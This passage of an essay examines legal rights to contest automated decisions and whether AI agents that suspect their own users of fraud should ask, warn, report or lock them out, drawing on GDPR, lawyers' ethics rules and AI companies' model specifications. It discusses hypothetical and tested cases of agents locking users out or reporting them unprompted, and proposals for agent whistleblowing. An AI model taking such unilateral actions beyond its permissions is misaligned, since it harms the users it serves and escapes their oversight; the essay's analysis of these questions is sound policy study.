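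The United Kingdom, by contrast, loosened its rules when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. Since February 2026, organisations there have generally been free to automate significant decisions that don't use sensitive data, but they must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

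In the United States, the rules vary by state. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have given people reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The state replaced the Act in May 2026, before it took effect (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, *Between Niti and Nyaya*, 2026). In California, the privacy regulator's rules require businesses, from January 2027, to notify people before using software to replace human judgment in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education or health care, and to let them opt out. A business can often avoid the opt-out by offering an appeal to a human who has the authority to overturn the decision.

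| Law | Does a human decide first? | When can the person answer? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception applies | In practice, usually after |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Not under this article | Explanation after, no right to a reply |
| Platform Work Directive | Yes, for account suspensions | After |
| UK Act of 2025 | Not usually required | After |
| Colorado's 2024 Act (replaced) | Not required | After |
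| California's rules | Only if the person opts out | Opt-out before, or appeal after |

None of these laws guarantees what Loudermill won, the right to hear the specific charge and answer it before the decision. California comes closest on timing, but a person who opts out of automated decisions in advance has not yet heard any accusation to answer. Legislators seem to have had loan and job applications in mind. An account suspension is closer to what Megarry called forfeiture, and English judges would have expected a hearing before that.

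People outside an agency may also be unable to enforce its duty to review decisions. Gaikwad and colleagues distinguish a government agency's internal duties from rights that an affected person can invoke. A North Carolina document, for example, directs state agencies to notify people whom AI may affect but creates no enforceable right. A 2024 federal memorandum required notice, an opt-out, human review and an appeal. Its April 2025 replacement kept the appeal and human oversight but dropped the notice and the opt-out. Without notice, people may not know that software was involved and may never think to appeal.

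### Whether human review works

The largest set of figures comes from social media. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms must let users complain about removed posts and suspended accounts, and may not use automation alone to decide those complaints. By early 2026, according to the European Commission, users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions, and platforms had reversed about 30% of them. Users can also go to independent dispute bodies. In the first half of 2025, these bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

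These rates cover only decisions that people complained about. Most people never complain, and those with a good case are more likely to, so these are not error rates for all moderation. A reversal also doesn't prove that the reviewer was right the second time. Still, a review system that reverses three in ten of the decisions it reviews clearly changes outcomes. The outside bodies may have a higher rate because outsiders are more willing to disagree with a platform, or just because only the strongest complaints reach them.

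Reviewers who work with software have often done worse than those who work without it. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that sometimes failed to point out a problem. Those students noticed only 59% of the problems the aid missed, while students without an aid noticed 97% of the same problems. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their gauges were correct.

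Professionals in Poland behaved much like the students in the laboratory task, which alone would be weak evidence about professional work. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the category but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that staff lacked time and worried about what their supervisors would think. Their rare disagreement therefore doesn't show that the software was nearly always right, though it may have been.

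Human reviewers do not always defer to automated recommendations. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen calls about possible child abuse see a risk score for each family. A technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could judge a call without relying on the score.

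That difference explains a lot of the evidence. The Allegheny staff had their own information and a real power to disagree, and the Dutch court could find neither at Uber. Ben Green, however, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in 2022 and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect. He also concluded that requiring it can make a bad system look acceptable. His conclusions apply most strongly to the routine approval of every output and less to appeals, where the affected person's objection gives the reviewer something to check.

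Even a good reviewer sees only the cases that people appeal. Suppose an agent locks out 1,000 people, 200 of them wrongly, and half of those 200 appeal. A reviewer who looks at the evidence afresh might restore access for 90 of those 100, leaving 110 people wrongly locked out. One who mostly trusts the agent might restore access for 20, leaving 180. Asking all 1,000 for their side before locking them out would also reach the 100 who are wrongly locked out and never appeal, which is a strong reason not to rely on review alone.

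Appeals can also disappoint the people who use them. In an online experiment published in 2020, Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios tested several ways for social media users to contest a moderation decision. None made the decision seem fairer or gave users a greater sense of control than having no appeal. Many users wrote about more than the decision itself, objecting to the platform's inconsistency or to automation in general. The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' study did value an appeal, but they had not yet lost anything, and people may think better of an appeal before they need it than while they are using it.

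### Whether these laws cover an agent that acts against its user

Suppose a delivery company gives its dispatchers an AI agent, and the agent suspends a dispatcher's account on suspicion that he is selling customer lists. Article 22 of the GDPR fits this case fairly well, because the dispatcher can't work and no human made the decision. The company is the controller, the GDPR's term for whoever determines why and how to process the data. A court would probably hold the company responsible even if it never told the agent to suspend anyone, because it gave the agent the power to do so.

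Article 22 fits the bookkeeping example badly because it entitles a person to human intervention by the controller. The firm is the controller of the data in its books, and the owner runs the firm, so the owner would be both the person entitled to the review and the person providing it.

The obvious alternative is the company that supplies the agent, which normally handles the data on the firm's behalf and is therefore a "processor" with fewer duties. Under Article 28, a processor that breaks the rules by determining the purposes and means of processing itself counts as a controller. The owner's lawyer could argue that the supplier did this when it trained a model that reports suspected fraud. The supplier would answer that it never chose to report anybody and that nobody intended what the model did. A court could accept either argument. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* points out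 that people can't meaningfully contest a government action if they can't tell who is responsible for it, and the owner would have the same difficulty contesting a private action.

The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect. The GDPR protects people, so the harm a missed payroll does to the firm is not enough on its own. If the agent declines one payment, the effect on the owner is probably too small. A week without access to the accounts could well be enough, particularly if the owner's income depends on them.

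A report is harder to classify. If the agent emails the police and an officer investigates before doing anything, the officer makes the decision that matters. But if the agent emails the bank and the bank's software freezes the account because of the email, sending the email may itself be an automated decision under the reasoning in SCHUFA's case, because the bank draws strongly on it. However, SCHUFA sold its scores to lenders for that purpose, and a court might not extend the ruling to an unexpected email.

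If Article 22 applies to a lockout that nobody planned, the lockout is probably illegal, since the contract did not require it, no statute authorised it and the owner never consented. But the quick rights in Article 22(3) apply only to automated decisions that the contract or consent exception allows. Against an illegal decision, the owner can complain to a data protection authority or sue, and either may take many months, while the wages are due on Friday.

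The other laws leave the same gap. The dispatcher might also be able to use Article 86 of the AI Act or California's rules, because both cover employment decisions. Neither covers bookkeeping for a small firm, and the owner does not find work through a platform. For now, the owner is most likely to get a prompt review if somebody arranged one before the agent started work.

### What a usable appeal would need

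AI companies have published little about human review or how people can contest automated decisions. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Nossel complains that Anthropic's statement of its model's values contains no appeals or remedies for users. She wants people to get notice and an explanation when a decision materially affects them, and a way to contest harmful outputs and unexplained refusals. Nossel sits on the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, so she naturally favours a similar body, though she admits that the Board's powers are sharply limited. Anthropic lets users appeal when it bans their accounts, but that appeal is against the company's decision, not an agent's, so it doesn't help an owner whose agent has changed the password to the payment system.

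Gaikwad and colleagues suggest testing any set of rules by asking who is affected, what harm the rules track, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct the problem. A small firm is likely to have overlooked the last two questions.

The owner must be able to appeal through a channel that doesn't depend on anything the agent has locked, such as a phone number on the firm's contract with the agent's supplier. The reviewer should call the owner back on a number recorded before the dispute, because the agent may have acted on signs that a thief was using the owner's login, and the thief can also appeal.

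The reviewer must be able to restore access without asking the agent. In a larger company this could be a manager who had no part in the accusation. In the bookkeeping example it could be the outside accountant or the supplier's support staff. But the accountant may be asleep when the lockout happens, or may have signed off on the payments in question. The support staff probably know nothing about the business and would have to read its private records. The firm should choose the reviewer when it sets up the agent, and the owner should know who it is.

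The order of the file also matters. If it opens with "suspected fraud, high confidence", the reviewer is in the same position as the students with the faulty cockpit aid. It would be better for the reviewer to read the invoices and the owner's explanation before the agent's conclusion. The agent's saved record should include its search terms so that the reviewer can see whether it searched for the wrong company name.

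The time limit for review should depend on the harm. Two weeks, the Platform Work Directive's limit, is far too long for a firm that pays wages on Friday. A reviewer could restore enough access within an hour for the firm to pay its staff, and take two days to review the disputed supplier. Like a paused payment, a lockout should have an end date, so that it doesn't continue because the reviewer never opened the file.

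When an appeal shows that an agent's report was wrong, the correction has to reach everyone who received the report. Clearing the owner in the agent's own log doesn't correct the email it sent to the bank. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, a controller that corrects someone's data must normally tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, and the same practice would suit an agent's reports. The correction should come from a person, say plainly what was wrong and ask the bank to lift any freeze. Even that may not undo the damage, so a reviewer can do far more good by checking a report before the agent sends it.

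Finally, if the agent has misjudged one sole trader, its supplier should search for similar cases at other firms and reopen them without waiting for each owner to complain, much as Michigan eventually reviewed its old fraud findings. The supplier should also count how many appeals succeed. A high number would suggest that the agent acts on too little evidence. A number close to zero could mean that the agent is very accurate, or that the reviewers are deferring to it, like the staff in Poland. To check, the supplier should have someone review a sample of the rejected appeals without seeing the first reviewer's answer.

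## Whether an AI agent should be the one to hold the hearing

Human review corrects an agent's decision only after the agent has made it. In the earlier examples, the bookkeeping agent held the hearing itself. Whether software should hold hearings at all depends on an argument that sounds simple but is missing a step.

### The argument and its premises

Someone who wants AI agents to respect the right to be heard could argue as follows:

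1. An AI agent can seriously harm the person it serves.
2. That person often knows something the agent doesn't, which would change what it ought to do.
3. Asking the person costs little.
4. So the agent should ask before it acts.

How much harm an agent can do depends on its permissions. An agent that can only read the books and write to the owner can do little harm beyond insulting an honest person. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay on how agents inside AI companies should report misconduct, quotes Anthropic's advice against giving its model Claude Opus 4.7 powerful tools in places where it may also see what looks like evidence of serious wrongdoing by an institution. A firm that follows this advice has less need of a hearing. But a bookkeeping agent needs access to email and payments, and evidence of fraud would turn up in the ledger, so a firm can't fully follow the advice if it wants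 an agent to keep its books.

The owner's knowledge matters most when the missing fact was never in a file. If a file contains the answer, the agent should look there before contacting anyone. In one of the essay's examples, an agent notices that someone has changed a safety test to skip three cases, which a note calls "flaky", or unreliable. The agent files no report because it finds that two senior engineers approved the change, a ticket describes the problem, and better tests have replaced the old ones.

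Sometimes the agent knows more than its principal. An owner may approve invoices without reading them, while the agent has read them all. The essay predicts that employees of AI companies will lose touch with the details of research as agents take over more of the work. They would then be less able to explain what happened, but they would still be the people to ask why, because a purpose or a permission has to come from somebody. The owner may also recognise a forged email planted in the mailbox to turn the agent against the owner.

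Asking a single question does little harm unless it warns a guilty person, as the earlier calculation showed, but asking habitually can do more. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, warned that asking users to confirm trivial actions could teach them to approve everything automatically.

Even if all three premises hold, they show only that the agent shouldn't act without asking, not that it may act once it has asked. A man who suspects his neighbour of stealing his ladder should talk to her before he breaks into her shed, because talking is easy and she may know where the ladder is. But he has no right to break into the shed, whatever she says.

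### When a procedure looks like permission

Judges developed the right to be heard to limit powers that bodies such as the board of works in Cooper's case already had. A board with no authority over Cooper's district would still have been trespassing if it had demolished his house, even after giving him a month's notice and a fair hearing.

An agent that suspects its own user is usually in the position of that other board, and a hearing procedure could make things worse. An operator might write, "Before locking a user out, tell them why and wait 24 hours." The operator means to protect users, but the instruction also implies that lockouts are part of the agent's job. A model given this instruction might lock out more people than a model given none about lockouts. This is a guess about how models interpret instructions, but a developer could easily test it.

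A formal hearing would also ask owners to justify their payments to their accounting software, which they don't normally have to do. It would set a deadline for responding, and missing that deadline would start to look like an admission. Michigan's unemployment agency treated silence as an admission, and unlike the software, it had a statutory duty to investigate claims.

A developer or operator can avoid much of this by deciding what the agent may do before deciding what procedure it must follow. The owner could tell the agent in advance to hold any large payment to an unregistered supplier and to phone at once. The agent would then have a real power to hold payments, which it could use fairly or unfairly. The 2025 Model Spec called for an agreed "scope of autonomy" of this kind, covering which goals the model could pursue, which side effects were acceptable, and when the model had to stop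 for approval. The model could not go beyond that scope even if doing so seemed to be in the user's best interest, so an unconvincing answer from the owner would give the agent no new powers.

A developer might still want an agent to ask questions before doing something the developer has forbidden. Models in tests have reported people without being told to, and a model that is about to break a rule may do less damage if it first asks a question whose answer could change its decision. But "never report your user, and if you do, hear them first" is a weaker prohibition than "never report your user". It would be better to train agents to routinely mention anything odd they find to the person they work for, whether or not any further step is possible.

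### What a lawyer would do

An agent's situation is more like a lawyer's than an official's. Lawyers work for their clients, learn their secrets and have no authority to punish them. The American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, on which US states base their own binding rules, cover what a lawyer should do when a client may be breaking the law.

Since 2023 the model text has expressly required lawyers to look into the facts when deciding whether to take on or continue a matter. Lawyers must not assist conduct they know is criminal or fraudulent, and must explain this limit to a client who expects such help. If the client then persists in using the lawyer's services for a crime or fraud, the lawyer must withdraw.

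The rules allow disclosure to outsiders only in a few situations. A lawyer may reveal a client's confidences to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. The lawyer may also do so to prevent a fraud that is reasonably certain to cause somebody substantial financial injury, if the client is using the lawyer's services to commit it. The official comments say that, where practicable, the lawyer should first try to persuade the client to do something that makes disclosure unnecessary. If that fails, the lawyer should reveal no more than the purpose requires.

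This conversation looks like a hearing but has a different purpose. Ridge's committee should have listened to him to make a better decision about him, whereas a lawyer talks to the client to help the client decide better. A bookkeeping agent that followed the lawyer's example would ask the owner who the supplier is. It would also explain that false invoices would make the firm's tax return wrong, that the owner can still correct it, and that the accountant can explain how. An owner who had been cheating might then stop. A lawyer would regard that as about the best available result, but at a hearing it would count at most as a reason for leniency.

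Software can argue for longer than any lawyer, so it needs to know when to drop the matter. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes guidance on this from the version of the Model Spec that OpenAI issued in October 2026. The model can point out consequences the user has overlooked, for instance before the user sends an angry email. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user would decide on reflection as a decision the user has already made.

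If the client is an organisation, the lawyer represents the organisation, even though its managers give the instructions. A lawyer who knows that an employee is breaking the law in a way likely to do the organisation substantial harm must normally refer the matter to someone higher up, and if necessary to the board. According to the comments, the lawyer may sometimes ask the employee to reconsider first. If the employee had innocently misunderstood the law and accepts the lawyer's advice, the matter may not need to go further.

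A lawyer may go outside the organisation only if the board, or whoever else has the final say, has failed to deal with a clear violation of law. The lawyer must also reasonably believe that the violation is reasonably certain to injure the organisation substantially.

Atlas, the agent in the simulated AI company, also first escalated within the company, as far as the chief executive. A lawyer would have gone to the board next, and could have written to outside auditors only about a clear violation of law. A company can overstate a safety result without clearly breaking the law.

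The bookkeeping agent has nobody above the owner to go to. Under the lawyer's rules, it would ask about the payments, warn the owner, and stop helping with them if it learned they were fraudulent. The exception for financial fraud would not apply, because vague invoices and a missing register entry fall far short of reasonable certainty.

Some of a lawyer's discretion also rests on safeguards that an agent lacks. A client can sue a lawyer who wrongly betrays them, and the state can take away the lawyer's licence. A lawyer who is unsure what the rules require can get confidential advice from another lawyer. The client also chose the lawyer, whereas an agent's behaviour comes largely from a developer the owner has never dealt with. Slavkovik and colleagues point out that the developer can inspect and change an agent's internal workings, while the user can only observe its behaviour and adjust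 some of it. The duties to inquire, warn and decline therefore suit an agent better than the lawyer's freedom to disclose.

### One model and millions of users

A lawyer with poor judgement harms their own clients, but a model can repeat the same mistake at every firm that uses it, so its tendency works more like a regulation than an individual decision. American law protects people differently from each.

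In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had paved a street and charged the cost to the owners of the land along it. The owners could object in writing, and some did, but the council approved the charges without giving them a chance to appear. The Supreme Court held that this violated due process. The owners were entitled to argue their objections, however briefly, and to offer proof if they needed to, however informal.

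In the later case, *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), Colorado had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%, and a company that owned property there objected that it had not had a hearing. The Court unanimously ruled against the company. Justice Holmes, who had dissented in *Londoner* without giving reasons, wrote that when a rule applies to more than a few people, they can't all have a direct voice in making it, and that their protection lies in "their power, immediate or remote, over those who make the rule". He distinguished *Londoner* because it involved a small number of people whom the city had charged on individual grounds.

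An agent that suspects fraud raises both problems. The owner may be the only person who can say whether this supplier did the work, but whether a missing register entry should count as a sign of fraud is a question about sole traders in general. If 5,000 owners each explain that their designer never registered a company, each explanation clears one firm, and the model still flags the next. The hearings may even hide this fault, because every case ends well.

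Holmes's answer does not easily apply to an AI company. People in Denver could vote out the politicians responsible for their taxes, but nobody votes for the people who train a model. An unhappy customer can at least switch to another product, but the designer whose payment the agent held up may not be a customer.

Publishing the rules partly fills the gap. American agencies must normally publish a proposed regulation and consider public comments before adopting it. AI companies have no such general duty, though OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for "a clear public framework" for how models behave. When the company revised the Spec in October, it asked people where they disagreed with the balance it had struck, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. The company alone decides what to do with the replies.

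A model's behavior can also differ from its published rules. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Anthropic admits something similar about its own document. The only way to learn which rule a model follows is to test it, and sole traders would learn more from the results than from any statement of values. An outside body could give the model a thousand invented ledgers, some with genuine suppliers that appear in no register, and publish how often it suspected fraud and what it did next.

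### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes the character and behaviour Anthropic wants from its models. In everyday disagreements, such as how to fix a fault in a program, Claude can voice concerns but should then do what the user wants. When something looks seriously wrong, the constitution favours raising concerns, seeking clarification or declining to continue over intervening alone, because Claude often has limited context, can't always verify what it reads, and may be unable to consult anyone before acting.

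The constitution accepts in principle that a model might rightly expose severe misconduct after exhausting its other options, but for now it tells Claude to more or less rule out unauthorised reporting to outsiders. Anthropic thinks that Claude's judgement is not yet good enough and that society has not prepared for such reports. The constitution also asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, even if it is confident in its reasoning. *Polkey* similarly held that employers could not skip consultation just because they felt sure of the result.

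OpenAI reached much the same rule for a different reason. Its 2025 Spec barred a model from acting as "an enforcer of laws or morality", for example by whistleblowing. If a user was having trouble with a colleague, the model could suggest what to say but must never contact the colleague on its own initiative.

The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the change, explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. But according to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what somebody "really" wants. He compared the two versions and considers them philosophically and practically similar.

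Anthropic's reasons are mainly about accuracy, so they would weaken if models became better judges and institutions learned to check the models' reports. Better models would weaken OpenAI's reason less because it is closer to the argument from respect, since even a model that was always right could be taking a decision that belonged to someone else. The contrast isn't complete, because Askell and colleagues also want Claude to respect people's right to decide matters within their own purview.

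OpenAI's reason is less convincing when the user is harming other people. An owner has the right to run the firm badly, but not to cheat its investors. Leaving the decision to the owner respects the owner's choices but doesn't protect the investors. Anthropic's reason still applies, because the agent may be wrong about whether anyone is cheating.

Under either company's approach, the agent would tell the owner about its concern and listen to the reply. If the reply was unsatisfactory, the agent could decline to help. Refusal is a mild consequence, so the procedure before it can be short.

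The 2025 Spec required models to limit side effects, such as sending emails or deleting files, and to seek confirmation where a mistake could be serious. Users could not override that requirement, but according to Mowshowitz, who regrets the change, the new Spec also lets them do so. People may generally give up a hearing that exists for their own benefit, so an owner should be able to tell an agent to stop checking with them. But an owner who says this is probably thinking of routine invoices, and the agent should not take it as permission to lock them out without warning.

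Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The bookkeeping example is difficult because the evidence is suspicious, the user is the only boss, and the possible victims are not part of the conversation.

### Reports through approved channels

An agent that follows its operator's instruction to send doubtful expense claims to the compliance office is not intervening alone. *AIs as Whistleblowers* goes further, proposing that AI companies give their internal agents access to whistleblowing channels and train them to use those channels. The paper notes that human whistleblowers risk their reputations, money and careers. Under this proposal, an agent would consider how likely and serious the misconduct is, and whether the agent lacks context that only an employee would have. If the user is the suspect, or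 might alert the suspect, the agent would sometimes report without telling the user.

This can be consistent with the right to be heard if the people who receive the report listen to the user before acting against them. An informant doesn't have to hold a hearing, and a human investigator might also delay telling a suspected thief about an inquiry. But the user's protection then depends entirely on the recipients. The essay acknowledges that false reports from agents could drown out the true ones, and that someone could use the channel to damage a colleague. It suggests that companies act on these reports as little as possible while their reliability is uncertain.

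The essay leaves open what an agent should do if the internal channel has failed and no regulator has set up another. Under Anthropic's current rule, the agent should still not report externally. Many companies may never create a channel, since an agent that reports its own company's misconduct could hurt profits. The essay suggests that regulation may be necessary.

Slavkovik and colleagues propose that an institution screen reports about the organisation behind an agent. If a report passes, the institution would open an investigation, limit who can read the disclosed material, and replace the reporter's identity with a pseudonym. A message that breaches confidentiality through a reporting channel but does not pass the checks would count as an unauthorised disclosure. They note that the law must also settle who is liable for a wrongful report.

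Pseudonyms protect human whistleblowers from revenge, but they could make it harder for people to answer an AI agent's accusation. An employee who knows that an agent made the accusation can ask whether it misread a scan or searched for the wrong name. The institution may have good reasons to hide which agent sent the report, but it should at least tell the accused that an agent sent it.

### Leaving the hearing to people

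The agent could ask questions or report through an approved channel, while people with authority over the matter hold the hearing and make the decision.

OpenAI described part of such an arrangement in its 2025 Spec. The model was not supposed to report anybody. But the company used automated monitoring to find possible policy violations, and after human review it might refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. A person is therefore in charge of the decision, but the passage does not mention asking the user for an explanation.

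In a larger firm, an agent that processes expenses might notice that an employee has claimed for a hotel on a day when the office's door records show them at work. It would ask the employee about the date, because it needs the answer to process the claim. If the reply didn't resolve the conflict, the agent would send the hotel bill, the door record and the reply to the finance manager, without recommending a penalty. The manager would tell the employee what the firm suspects, hear their side and decide.

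The manager has the authority that the agent lacks, so the hearing limits a real power, as it did in *Ridge*. The agent also doesn't have to judge its own suspicion. And the employee can argue with a person who is accountable for the result, which partly addresses Fuller's concern about whether a machine can respond to reasons.

The agent should still ask its question before it passes the matter on. Suppose it flags 40 claims a month and a proper hearing takes the manager three hours. Hearing all 40 would take 120 hours, and the manager would soon start skimming the files. If a one-line question clears up 30 of the claims, hearing the other ten takes 30 hours. The manager should also check a few of the cleared claims, in case the agent accepts weak answers too easily.

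A small firm has no such manager, and a guilty owner can still make the payments by hand and go on cheating an investor. A developer that accepts this result lets some frauds continue in order to protect honest owners from mistaken reports. The agent's note in the books limits the damage a little. A tax authority that later saw the note and wanted to penalise the owner would have to follow its own rules on notice and reply.

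When people hold the hearing, the agent becomes something like a witness, and the employee can test it in ways that would be impossible with a human. The employee could give the agent the correct date and watch it repeat the comparison. Asking the agent why it was originally suspicious is less reliable, for the same reason that its written reasoning is less reliable. If the developer has since updated the model, the employee may also be questioning a different model from the one that raised the suspicion. The manager should therefore rely on the records the agent saved at the time and treat its later explanations with some caution.
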